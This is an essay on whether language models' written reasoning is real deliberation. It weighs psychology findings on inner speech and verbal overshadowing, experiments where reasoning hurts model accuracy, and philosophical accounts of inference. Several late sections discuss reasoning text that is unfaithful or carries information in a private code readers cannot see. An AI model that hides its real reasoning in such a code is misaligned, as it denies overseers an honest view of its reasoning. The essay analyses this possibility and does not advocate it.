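The comparison of solutions with the same plan is also relevant to serial computation, because each extra token took another forward pass. If extra passes helped regardless of what the model wrote, solutions with at least 50% more tokens should have been more accurate. For most reasoning models, they weren't. But the shorter solutions were already complete, so the models may have had all the computation they needed. The result doesn't show what would happen if a model had fewer passes than the problem requires.

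A gain from longer reasoning is harder to interpret, because a model that checks its answer both writes down new results and runs more passes to compute them. To see whether the later answer depends on what the check says, an experimenter could let the model finish the check, replace it with filler of the same length, and ask for the answer immediately. If the model went back to its earlier mistake, the text of the check would have mattered. If it still gave the corrected answer, either the text was unnecessary or the model could correct the mistake in a single pass. The experimenter would therefore also need to test the same filler without letting the model write a check first.

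## Human inner speech, thinking aloud and verbal overshadowing

Psychologists have similarly asked whether putting a thought into words helps people think or only reports thinking that would have happened anyway. It can also interfere, as when a witness describes a face and then has more trouble recognising it.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Researchers often ask people to think aloud while solving a problem, then treat what they say as data. This works only if speaking doesn't change the thinking. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that it depends on what the person has to put into words, and they distinguished three levels:

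1. Voicing a thought that is already in words. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "six sevens are 42, carry four".
2. Recoding a thought that isn't in words. Someone picturing a route might say "left at the church".
3. Explaining a thought. Someone who has to say why they turned left must look for a reason, which brings in information they weren't using.

On this account, voicing and recoding leave the course of thought unchanged, though they may slow it down. Explaining can change it.

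Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the distinction in 2011 by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (*r* = −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the effect remained indistinguishable from zero after they accounted for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Every kind of verbal report tended to slow people down.

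Thinking aloud therefore seems mostly to report thought. An average effect near zero could still include gains on some tasks and losses on others. Some researchers have found that speaking makes it harder to recognise faces and solve insight problems, where people can't easily observe how they reach the solution.

Explaining can help people learn. In a 1994 experiment, Michelene Chi and colleagues had eighth-grade students explain a passage about the circulatory system to themselves, sentence by sentence. These students understood the passage better than students who read it twice. Rereading also gave students extra time with the text, though not necessarily as much, so the benefit probably came at least partly from what the explanations added.

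But looking for reasons can worsen people's judgements. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) asked students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts than students who simply rated them. One explanation is that they looked for the jam with the best reasons in its favour rather than the best jam. Texture, for instance, may be easier to put into words than flavour.

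### Describing a face

*Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990) reports the best-known case in which describing something made people worse at recognizing it. Participants watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Later, everyone tried to pick the robber out of a lineup, and those who had described him did 25% worse.

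Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so many laboratories repeated the experiment independently. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) combines their results for two versions of the experiment. Participants who described the robber immediately after the video were 4% less likely to identify him than the control group, and those who described him 20 minutes later were 16% less likely.

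Timing matters, but the two versions don't show which interval is responsible. They reversed the order of the description and an unrelated filler task, so the later description was also closer to the lineup. The memory may have been easier to disturb after 20 minutes, or the description may have interfered more because it was still fresh when participants saw the lineup.

Schooler's commentary on the replication, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), calls the support for verbal overshadowing "unequivocal" and suggests that timing and other factors may explain why earlier researchers had trouble reproducing it. The effect is real, but both new estimates are smaller than the original. Fewer correct choices don't prove that memory got worse, since describing someone could make a witness more reluctant to choose anyone.

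Ericsson (2002) discussed verbal overshadowing within the framework he had developed with Simon. The procedures that leave performance unchanged let people express their thoughts freely, whereas participants in the robbery experiment had to produce a description they might never have formed otherwise.

The harm seems to depend on how well words suit the material. Psychologists have found overshadowing with other things people perceive, such as the taste of wine, but not with spoken statements, which are easy to put into words, or with logical problems. A description such as "brown hair, thin face" fits many people, so it can't replace the details that distinguish one face from another.

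### Blocking inner speech

People who work silently may still be talking to themselves. To test whether this inner speech helps, researchers use articulatory suppression, in which participants repeat an irrelevant word, such as "the", while doing another task. The repetition occupies the speech system but leaves them free to think in other ways.

One such task is alternating between adding and subtracting. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) describes earlier findings that articulatory suppression makes people worse at this when they have to remember which operation comes next, but not when a colour or a plus or minus sign indicates it. People therefore seem to use inner speech as a reminder, perhaps by silently saying "add" and then "subtract". A symbol on the screen can provide the same information, so the benefit comes from the information rather than the sound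 or grammar of the words. Reasoning text that a model uses as a record would help in much the same way.

### People with little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan compared people who naturally differ in how much inner speech they report. They recruited 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores from a pool of 1,037 who had answered a questionnaire about how they think. The table gives results from three of the study's four tasks.

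| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recall five dissimilar words in order | 4.19 correct | 3.69 correct |
| Recall five similar-sounding words in order | 3.43 correct | 3.02 correct |
| Recognise rhymes with similar spelling | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Recognise rhymes with different spelling | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Alternate adding and subtracting without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |

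In the rhyme task, participants saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and judged whether the names rhymed. People with less inner speech did worse at this and at remembering words. These differences disappeared among participants who said they had talked out loud during the task, which suggests that speech can help whether it is silent or aloud. But participants chose whether to talk, and only 23 of the 93 did so in the memory task, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned them to speak or stay silent would provide.

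Inner speech made no reliable difference to how accurately or quickly people alternated between adding and subtracting. This result can be reconciled with the suppression experiments, because suppression suddenly takes away a tool that many people normally use, while people with little inner speech may have found other ways to keep track long ago. The study was also too small to detect modest differences reliably.

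In the fourth task, participants judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. They took longer to tell two different dogs apart than to tell a dog from a cat (923 versus 843 milliseconds). The delay was about the same however much inner speech people had, so the result doesn't support the idea that two dogs are harder to tell apart because they bring the same word to mind.

Nedergaard and Lupyan propose the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech, though many people in their low-scoring group reported having some. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the memory and rhyme results as a real contribution but calls the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all unfounded. The study also grouped people by what they reported about themselves, so another difference between the groups, such as how carefully they worked, could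 explain some of the results.

Other evidence for wordless thought also relies on self-report. When researchers interrupt people at random moments and ask about their experience, about 22% of the reports describe a definite thought without any words, images or other symbols. One participant was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, but experienced no words or pictures. However, people who report such thoughts could have been using the same processes as in inner speech without being aware of them.

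In *The activity view of inner speech*, Martínez-Manrique and Vicente (2015) argue that inner speech is a form of speaking, with the same range of uses as speaking aloud and no special function in thought. The review *Inner Speech* similarly notes that people may typically do some complex thinking in inner speech without needing to.

### Thinking without language

The strongest evidence that people can think without language comes from those who have lost much of it. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some patients have serious difficulty with both words and grammar but can still do mathematics, reason about causes, solve logical problems and work out what another person believes.

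Brain scans of healthy people fit this pattern. A network in the left hemisphere responds when people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. It doesn't respond to mathematics or some other kinds of reasoning, which activate a separate network that handles many demanding tasks. In *The Language of Thought is not Language* (2024), Kean, Fung and colleagues apply the same approach to formal logic.

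Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language, at least in adults. Language might still make some thinking easier or help children develop the ability to think, but they call the evidence on both possibilities complex and controversial. For example, language can compress the sight of nine objects into the word "nine". But the numeral "9" does the same without engaging the brain's language areas, so the benefit may come from having a symbol rather than a word.

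*Talking to Ourselves* argues the opposite for arithmetic, that people calculate with number words and don't just use them to communicate the result. The aphasia cases are evidence that people don't need those words to calculate, though healthy people may still normally use them. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He draws on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, so he mostly offers a different account of what language is rather than challenging the data.

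Drijvers, Small and Skipper challenge the brain-imaging evidence more directly, in a letter about a related review from Fedorenko's group. They argue that language is widely distributed across the brain, and that researchers would see this if they studied more natural language and relied less on averaging and on subtracting one scan from another. If so, low activity in the language network wouldn't prove that a person is thinking without language. The evidence from people with aphasia would be harder to explain this way, because researchers tested their use of words and grammar directly.

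### Testing models on tasks where words hurt people

These findings suggest a way to look for tasks on which reasoning text might harm models. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, then compared models' answers with and without written reasoning. They propose that people and models may share a difficulty if it comes from the task or from the limits of language, but they don't claim that the two work in the same way.

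Each cell in the table gives the result for direct answers, then for written reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the third row, which gives the average number of passes the model needed to learn a list, so lower is better.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise strings from an invented grammar | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
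| Recognise a face | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Learn labels with exceptions (passes) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Spot a logical inconsistency | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choose the best of four similar apartments | 47 → 45 | 35 → 50 | 50 → 62 |

Models mostly did worse with reasoning on the first three tasks, as people do. In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them. People can often do this without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments they did worse when they tried to put the rules into words. Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning similarly hurt models' performance on other tasks that involve inferring a rule from examples.

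The largest loss Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, is the difference between two models. On a random subset of the grammar problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, while the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. Since o1-preview's reasoning can't be turned off, its direct score is unknown. GPT-4o's drop of 23.1 points on the full set is better evidence because both scores come from the same model.

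Liu and colleagues tested six models on face recognition, and all six scored lower with reasoning, though one model's loss could easily be chance. Each model saw one face and had to find the same person among five faces that all fitted the same basic description. Two weaker models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they replied that all the pictures showed the same person.

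The third task shows most clearly that the content of the reasoning caused the harm. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over up to 15 passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. A model could get every label right by memorising the plates, but when GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it tended to rely on that feature and stalled at about eight out of ten. In the human version, people who had to explain the labels made the same kind of mistake.

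When Liu and colleagues told the model to match the licence plates, it learned as quickly with reasoning as without it. The extra text therefore slowed learning only when it led the model to look for a general rule instead of using the plates.

### Where people and models came apart

The other three tasks gave mixed results. To test logic, Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of statements such as "If A, then always B" and "A, but not B". People without training in logic become worse at noticing the contradiction if they first explain how both statements could be true. Reasoning improved GPT-4o's score by about 40 points on two of the three sets of statements, probably because its training included a lot of formal logic. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which did best without reasoning, generally got worse with it.

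In the cups task, people do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Models have no experience of tilting cups, and reasoning made no reliable difference to their performance. However, the test used only 100 problems, so it could have missed a modest effect.

In the apartment task, the original human participants saw 48 statements for four seconds each, and they chose better after being distracted than after deliberating. The models could reread every statement. Written reasoning helped both Claude models, often by more than ten points, because they could add up the advantages and disadvantages. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the closest choices, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

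Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatches to differences in knowledge, experience and memory, but acknowledge that their changes to the tasks could be responsible. Limiting the model's memory of the statements in the apartments task would test the memory explanation directly. If memory explains the difference, reasoning should then stop helping or begin to hurt.

They also checked whether their 50 comparisons showed more harm than randomly chosen ones would. None of 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' results had as large an average loss. But the 50 comparisons came from only six tasks, and results from different models on one task aren't independent, so the check overstates how certain the pattern is. Human research seems useful for finding tasks where reasoning may hurt a model, but only three of the six cases showed a consistent loss.

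Some newer results also show losses from longer reasoning. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant but hurt on some questions about simple physics and the scope of words in a sentence. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people know or believe. Models may write more when they are struggling, but limiting reasoning tokens reduced these failures, so the length or content of the reasoning seems to have contributed.

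### People can keep thinking without words

A person can keep thinking after they stop talking. For example, someone silently adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon can recall 74, hold it in mind, recall 6 and then add them. More time allows more steps, with or without words. A standard language model needs another token for each further forward pass, so removing its reasoning text also removes those passes.

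This means that similar experiments on people and models don't remove the same things.

| Experiment on people | Closest test on a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Work silently | Direct answer | The person can take many steps before answering, while the model has one pass |
| Repeat an irrelevant word | Filler tokens | The person can still think step by step, while filler adds no serial steps |
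| Think aloud | Write reasoning text | The person's thinking could continue without the words, while the model's later passes start from what it has written |
| Describe a face | Describe an image before answering | The description may disturb the person's memory, but it can't change what a standard transformer has already computed for the image |

The silent participants in the think-aloud studies could still work through the problem, so the near-zero effect of thinking aloud in people is not evidence that reasoning text does nothing in models. A person answering under a deadline too short for more than one step would be a closer match for a model answering directly.

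The last row of the table also affects how to interpret Liu and colleagues' face results. The model's drop in performance resembles the human one, but it can't come from a damaged memory in the way a person's might. The description could still draw the model's attention away from the image or lead it to answer from the words.

Reasoning text may be more like a notebook than inner speech. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares it to the notes people make to avoid holding a whole calculation in short-term memory. The paper tested ChatGPT models on questions designed to prompt a quick wrong answer. Written reasoning helped the models avoid those answers, though they still solved most of the questions when told to give the shortest possible answer. The notebook comparison is also imperfect, since people can think for as long as they like between notes.

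Models that reason in vectors, such as Hao and colleagues' Coconut, come closer to silent human thought. A fairer version of the human experiments would give such a model the same number of passes with and without words. Any remaining difference would then come from what the words add or leave out, rather than from the number of passes.

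## When reasoning text counts as deliberation

Reasoning text might be part of a model's deliberation or only an aid to it, the way a notebook aids a person's thinking. Which is true depends partly on experiments and partly on what deliberation is. Here, deliberation means weighing considerations to settle what to believe or do, where the weighing guides the outcome. Someone choosing between a cheap flat far from work and a more expensive one nearby deliberates in this sense.

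Adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon involves no weighing, so it is closer to inference, which means drawing a conclusion from things one already accepts. But deliberation usually includes inferences, such as working out how much time a longer journey would take each month, so most deliberation must at least meet the conditions for inference.

### Following a rule, and taking premises as support

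The philosopher John Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, describes someone who believes that platypuses aren't mammals if they lay eggs, and then sees one lay an egg and comes to believe that they do. These two beliefs cause a third, that platypuses aren't mammals. Many processes can cause a belief, so Broome asks what would make this one reasoning. He answers that the person follows a rule to derive the new belief's content from the contents of the old ones. The rule here is modus ponens, which lets one derive *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*".

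A content is what someone believes or intends. Broome insists that the person operates on these meanings, not on the symbols that represent them. The person needn't be able to state the rule, just as speakers follow rules of grammar that they couldn't write down. Someone who follows a bad rule, such as deriving *p* from *q* and "if *p* then *q*", is still reasoning, though incorrectly.

The rule must also distinguish between kinds of attitude. If you intend to go to a conference and believe that you can't go without registering, you can reason to an intention to register. If you only believe that you will go, you may reason to a different attitude. Saying sentences to yourself is one way to bring contents to mind, but Broome doesn't think reasoning needs words.

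His account covers only conscious reasoning. Changing a model's text can't show whether the model is conscious, so the comparisons below concern only whether the rest of his account could apply.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) adds a requirement he calls the Taking Condition. Suppose you remember that it rained last night, and you know that if it rained, the streets are wet. To infer that the streets are wet, you must take the two premises to support that conclusion and draw it for that reason. The condition would explain why almost nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The axioms imply the theorem, but without the proof an ordinary person can't see them as supporting it.

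It is hard to say what this taking consists of. If it is a further belief that one claim supports another, the condition seems too demanding, since children can work out where a friend is hiding without having the idea of support. If it is a mental state that represents a rule, then applying the rule requires another inference, which requires another rule, and so on without end. Boghossian leans towards treating rule-following as unanalysable, and allows in a later paper that quick inferences like the one about rain don't seem to include any explicit state of taking.

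He is firmer that automatic processes don't count as inference. He takes inference to be something a whole person does, which rules out a mechanism inside the person that moves from premises to conclusion. A single forward pass looks a lot like such a mechanism.

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, gives automatic processes a larger role. On his view, you follow a rule when you are disposed to act in a certain way and to have the act seem right to you relative to that rule. If you answer "125" when someone asks for 67 + 58, the answer seems right, and you would give it up if you checked and got something else. If you pick 125 as a random number, there is nothing to check. Automatic processes determine what seems right to you, but they also guide your fingers when you sign a letter, and signing is still something you do. By the same reasoning, a model's whole run could count as reasoning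 even though each forward pass is automatic.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum go further in *Inferential Transitions*. They hold that the core of inference is a transition between discursive (roughly, sentence-like) mental representations, guided by rules built into the thinker's architecture. They think this is enough for an implicit kind of taking. A forward pass that recalled 74 and 6 and added them might then qualify as inference if its vectors are the right kind of representation and trained weights count as architecture, though both conditions are open to dispute.

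### Deliberation as an action, and notebooks as memory

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2012) use "deliberation" to mean voluntary thinking, which makes deliberating an action. If every action done for a reason needed prior deliberation, then deliberating for a reason would need earlier deliberation, which would need still earlier deliberation, and nobody could begin. They conclude that people can respond to reasons through processes that aren't voluntary, and that deliberation depends on them.

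Their argument removes one objection to treating reasoning text as deliberation, which is that a model selects each sentence through a series of forward passes in which nobody can point to any deliberating. People don't deliberate about which consideration should come to mind next either. The argument also separates failing to deliberate from failing to respond to reasons. The two are easy to confuse, but a system that never deliberates may still respond to reasons.

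Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the body. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their argument into two parts. The first is that an external device someone always carries and uses, such as a calculator, may be part of that person's cognitive processing. The second is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. For example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he consults constantly. When he looks up where the museum is, the entry in his notebook does the job that memory does for Inga, who remembers the location.

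Some critics reply that ink on paper has meaning only because people give it one, whereas a thought has meaning on its own. That objection is harder to apply to reasoning text, because the information a model takes from the text could differ from the meaning readers give it. A standard transformer also depends on the text more than Otto depends on his notebook, since Otto can keep thinking while the notebook is closed.

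Something can be part of a mind without deliberating. A notebook of addresses, for example, stores beliefs but doesn't weigh reasons. At most, Clark and Chalmers give a reason not to exclude reasoning text merely because it lies outside the network.

### Four questions for an experiment

These accounts suggest four questions about a model's text and its answer. Suppose someone choosing between two flats tells a model that their time matters most. The model writes, "The flat by the river saves £200 a month but adds two hours of travel a day," and then recommends the flat in town.

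1. Does the answer depend on the text? If the model recommends the same flat with the text deleted, the text didn't guide this choice.
2. Does it depend on what the text carries? An experimenter can replace the sentence with filler of the same length. If the advice is just as good, the sentence contributed nothing beyond its positions.
3. Does the carried information match the reader's meaning? Rewording the sentence should leave the advice alone, and changing what it means should be able to change the advice, however small the edit.
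4. Does the meaning support the answer and produce it in the right way? If "two hours" becomes "two minutes", the case for the flat in town collapses, and a model that was weighing the two considerations should switch.

The first question applies on every account, because text that makes no difference to an answer can't have guided it. The second reflects Otto's use of his notebook, which he values for the information in it. The third comes from Broome's view that reasoning operates on meanings, though these needn't be the meanings a reader would find in the text. This question also matters to anyone who wants to learn what the model considered by reading its words. The last question combines the Taking Condition with the idea of weighing.

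A "no" to any of these questions is a reason not to take the text at face value, but it doesn't tell us about the rest of the system. The answers can also vary between problems, so they describe how a model behaves on a particular task rather than the model in general.

### Right answer, wrong cause

The phrase "in the right way" is meant to address a problem that philosophers call deviant causation. In an example Boghossian borrows from Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Aline, is so startled that he drops his coffee, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helps cause his belief about the shirt, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

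Something similar could happen when a model is asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Suppose it writes, "Tungsten makes good filaments for light bulbs. Edison received his patent for the light bulb in 1880," and then answers 80, which is correct. The text is true and about tungsten, and the model has used its ordinary meaning to get from filaments to Edison and from Edison to a date. The model would have answered something else without the text, but nothing in the text is a reason to believe that the sum is 80.

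That case is easy to spot because the text is a bad argument for the answer. A harder case resembles Boghossian's second example, a habitual depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" always sets off the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but the person doesn't infer the second from the first. Suppose a model is asked whether the two atomic numbers add up to 80, writes "74 + 6 = 80", and answers "yes". If it has learned to say "yes" after any equation, the text both supports and causes the answer, but the fact that it supports the answer plays no part in causing it.

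An experimenter could test for the habit by editing the text so that it gives carbon's number as 7 and the total as 81. A model that used the equation's meaning would then answer "no", as long as it relied on the text over its own knowledge, while a model with the habit would still answer "yes". A single edit may not be enough, because a subtler shortcut could produce the same answer as good reasoning in that case. This is less likely to happen across many problems that vary the premises, the conclusion and the strength of the support.

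Asking a model why it gave an answer won't settle whether its reasoning text counts as deliberation. Boghossian rejects the proposal that something is your reason if you would cite it when asked. What you would say later is good evidence about your reasons, but it can't make something your reason, because a reason must have led you to the conclusion at the time. He also doesn't think the Taking Condition solves the problem of deviant causation, because the taking itself has to cause the conclusion in the right way, and he doesn't define "the right way".

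### What four results would mean

Experiments could come out in four broad ways. The table gives the consequences of each for the text, for the hidden computation (inside the forward passes and never shown in the text), and for the whole system of network and text. It labels each account by its main idea: "rule" for Broome, "taking" for Boghossian, "action" for Arpaly and Schroeder, and "notebook" for Clark and Chalmers.

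| Result | The text | The hidden computation | The whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler does as well as reasoning | All four: it isn't part of the thinking, because the answer doesn't need anything it says. | Rule: it may apply rules to contents. Taking: it is too automatic to be inference. Action: it may respond to reasons without deliberating. Notebook: it needs no external record. | Rule: it may reason silently. Taking: it infers only if the system takes certain facts to support its answer. Action: it may respond to reasons, with no sign of deliberation. Notebook: its thinking doesn't extend into the text. |
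| Only meaningful reasoning works | Rule and taking: it can express the premises. Action: writing it may be the deliberating. Notebook: it can be part of the thinking. | Rule: it carries out the steps between sentences. Taking: it makes inference possible without itself inferring. Action: it supplies the responses to reasons that deliberation depends on. Notebook: it is the inner part of a joint process. | Rule: it reasons if it follows a rule and the step seems right to it. Taking: it infers if it takes the text to support the answer. Action: it deliberates if it writes voluntarily and for reasons. Notebook: it thinks partly by means of the text. |
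| The text must carry information, but not the reader's meaning | Rule and taking: it can express premises only in the model's own code. Action: the words don't show what any deliberation is about. Notebook: it can still be part of the thinking. | Rule: it may apply rules to the decoded contents. Taking: decoding alone isn't inference. Action: it may respond to reasons that no reader can see. Notebook: it writes and reads the record. | All four: it might meet the same conditions as a system that uses ordinary meaning, but a reader couldn't tell from the words what it had considered. |
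| Both content and extra positions contribute | Rule and taking: it can express some of the premises. Action: it may be only part of the deliberating. Notebook: it can be part of the thinking, but is an incomplete record. | Rule: it may include unwritten steps of reasoning. Taking: those steps count only as part of what the whole system does. Action: it may respond to reasons that the text leaves out. Notebook: it does some of the work without the record. | All four: it resembles a person who writes down some steps and does others in their head. The conditions for reasoning or deliberating stay the same. |

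The accounts disagree most when filler does as well as reasoning, because only the hidden computation is left to assess. They come closest to agreeing about the text when only meaningful reasoning works. The last column still lists many conditions for that case, because the result settles the first three questions but not the fourth. For example, a model that merely copies the last number it sees could still need the equation "74 + 6 = 80".

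The verdicts of Boghossian's taking account depend on what plays the role of the person in a language model. Boghossian did not have to make this choice, because he contrasts a person with the automatic processes inside them. The natural candidate is the whole run, with its many forward passes and the text that connects them. Someone who thinks that nothing in a language model plays that role would answer "no" in every case under the taking account, whatever the experiments found.

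### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop calling these tokens thoughts or reasoning. They say the labels are wishful, have little evidence to support them, encourage misplaced trust and may misdirect research. They don't deny that the tokens raise accuracy. They ask whether a reader can logically follow the text to the solution, and set aside whether models reason like people.

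DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" in the middle of a solution. When a person says "aha", their mental state has usually just changed. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such lasting internal state to change, because its next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token of input. R1 also writes pages of text on simple problems, which makes the reasoning hard to check. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that readers notice a few familiar phrases and assume the rest is sound.

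Where a program can check the text, they find only a loose connection between valid reasoning and correct answers. They rely heavily on maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, who trained models on search logs from the wrong problem. They accept that some passages may read as real reasoning, but suggest that the resemblance could be accidental, a result of imitating routines in human writing, and that it may fade as developers reward only final answers.

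They propose to think of the tokens as additions to the prompt. If *T* is the task and *PA* is the added text, the text is useful when

P(the model solves *T* given *T* + *PA*) > P(the model solves *T* given *T* alone)

*PA* can meet this condition without making sense to a person. On this view, training teaches the model to find text that satisfies the inequality for each new task.

Text that gives a reason for the answer can also meet the condition. "Tungsten has atomic number 74" raises the chance of a correct sum whether the model uses the number or responds to some quirk of the phrasing. The inequality identifies text that helps but doesn't show how it helps, which is the subject of the four questions.

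Invalid steps in the text are also weak evidence that it isn't deliberation. Broome and Boghossian both insist that bad reasoning is still reasoning. A student who makes two errors that cancel out has still worked through the problem, and a log with an illegal step may likewise have guided the answer. It is stronger evidence against guidance if the answer stays the same when its supposed reasons change. The results with swapped logs come closer to showing this, but only for models trained on mismatched logs. They may not apply to a model trained on human writing, which could have learned what words ordinarily mean.

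The argument about "aha" is also too hasty. The forward pass that produces the word can differ greatly inside from the one before it, for instance because it has detected a contradiction, and adding one token can change a great deal, as adding "not" to a sentence does. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to treat each "aha" as a report of an insight, since a model could write the word out of habit.

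Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's answer should come from checking the solution. That advice would be sensible even if the model did deliberate, because a persuasive argument can have a false conclusion. The 2026 version of their paper cites an experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people saw a model's answers but couldn't check them independently. Showing the reasoning text, or a summary of it, made people trust the answers more whether or not they were right, so people accepted more wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone.

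### Text as stored state

Levy and colleagues agree that reasoning text doesn't faithfully explain what the model computes, but they think critics have said too little about what the text is instead. In *State over Tokens*, they describe it as the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next forward pass needs to continue the computation.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where a program can compute each number from the ones before it. To find the sixth number, the program has to write the first five and read them back. But "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how the program got 42, because the list contains only results, and a different method could have produced the same list. A program could also compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, which would leave just 1, 5 and 42.

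Levy and colleagues use the example to argue against two common assumptions, that the text is complete and that it means the same thing to the model as to the reader. The text needs to contain only what later passes will use, and the model could be using a code. They add that if a text is meant to serve as both state and explanation, the two purposes can conflict, since the most useful notes for continuing a calculation may describe it poorly.

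All of this is a reason not to read the text as a description of the computation, but text can be deliberation without being such a description. Someone who says, "Platypuses lay eggs, so they aren't mammals," is expressing their reasoning, even though the sentence describes platypuses rather than the speaker's brain and the speaker may be unable to name the rule they followed. Similarly, "tungsten has atomic number 74" could be a premise that a model uses, even though it doesn't describe layers or attention. The text's incompleteness therefore matters for understanding how the network works, but much less for deciding whether the text is part of a piece of reasoning.

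The possibility of a code is more serious, because it would break the connection between the words and the premises. But text can store state and still have its ordinary meaning. The Catalan program reads 14 back as the number 14, which is why writing it down was useful. Levy and colleagues suggest that an elaborate code might conflict with a model's training on human language or take extra computation. If so, the text's meaning as state would usually match its ordinary meaning, but they leave open whether it does.

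They also say that reasoning text's double role, as a message for readers and a state for the model, is new in human experience. But Otto's notebook already has such a role. A friend can read the museum's address in it, and Otto depends on the same entry to get there. It would be new if the friend found one address in the notebook and Otto reliably found another.

### Two inferences that fail

If a model does as well on the tungsten question after a row of dots as it does after written reasoning, it didn't need the words for that question. It may still have deliberated, but we would have to look for evidence of that in its hidden computation. Someone who says "um" for ten seconds while choosing between two flats can still be weighing them. People also solve problems about equally well whether they think aloud or in silence, and no one takes this to mean that they weren't thinking.

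When filler tokens such as dots improve a model's answers, the evidence for hidden deliberation can point either way. In one large model, researchers could decode both atomic numbers from the internal states at the dots, and changing those states changed some of the answers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might count such a process as inference, but Boghossian would require something more. In another model, filler helped even when the filler tokens had no access to the question, so a gain from filler does not prove hidden deliberation.

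Dependence on content does not prove deliberation. A spreadsheet cell that adds two others shows 80 when they contain 74 and 6, and 81 when the 6 becomes a 7. It depends on exactly the right information and combines it by a correct rule, with no deviant causes. Few people would say the spreadsheet had deliberated, or even inferred anything. On Broome's account, it has no beliefs for a rule to operate on, and no result seems right or wrong to it.

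Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, argues that a simple robot can't reason if it updates its beliefs reliably but can't ask whether one claim follows from another and let the answer guide what it believes. Boghossian worries that this standard would exclude young children too. Reasoning models do write questions such as "does that follow?", but they could have learned the phrase from people who were checking their own work. Writing the question counts toward deliberation only if what the model writes next depends on whether the step actually followed.

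Better evidence would come from how a model handles mistakes. Suppose it has recommended the flat in town and then finds that it misread a journey of two minutes as two hours. It might withdraw its advice after this error, but keep it after an equally prominent error about the colour of the front door. That would resemble Broome's description of an answer that seemed right and then failed a check. But a programmer could hand-code the same pattern, so on Boghossian's account it would remain open whether anything in the system had taken the length of the journey as a reason.
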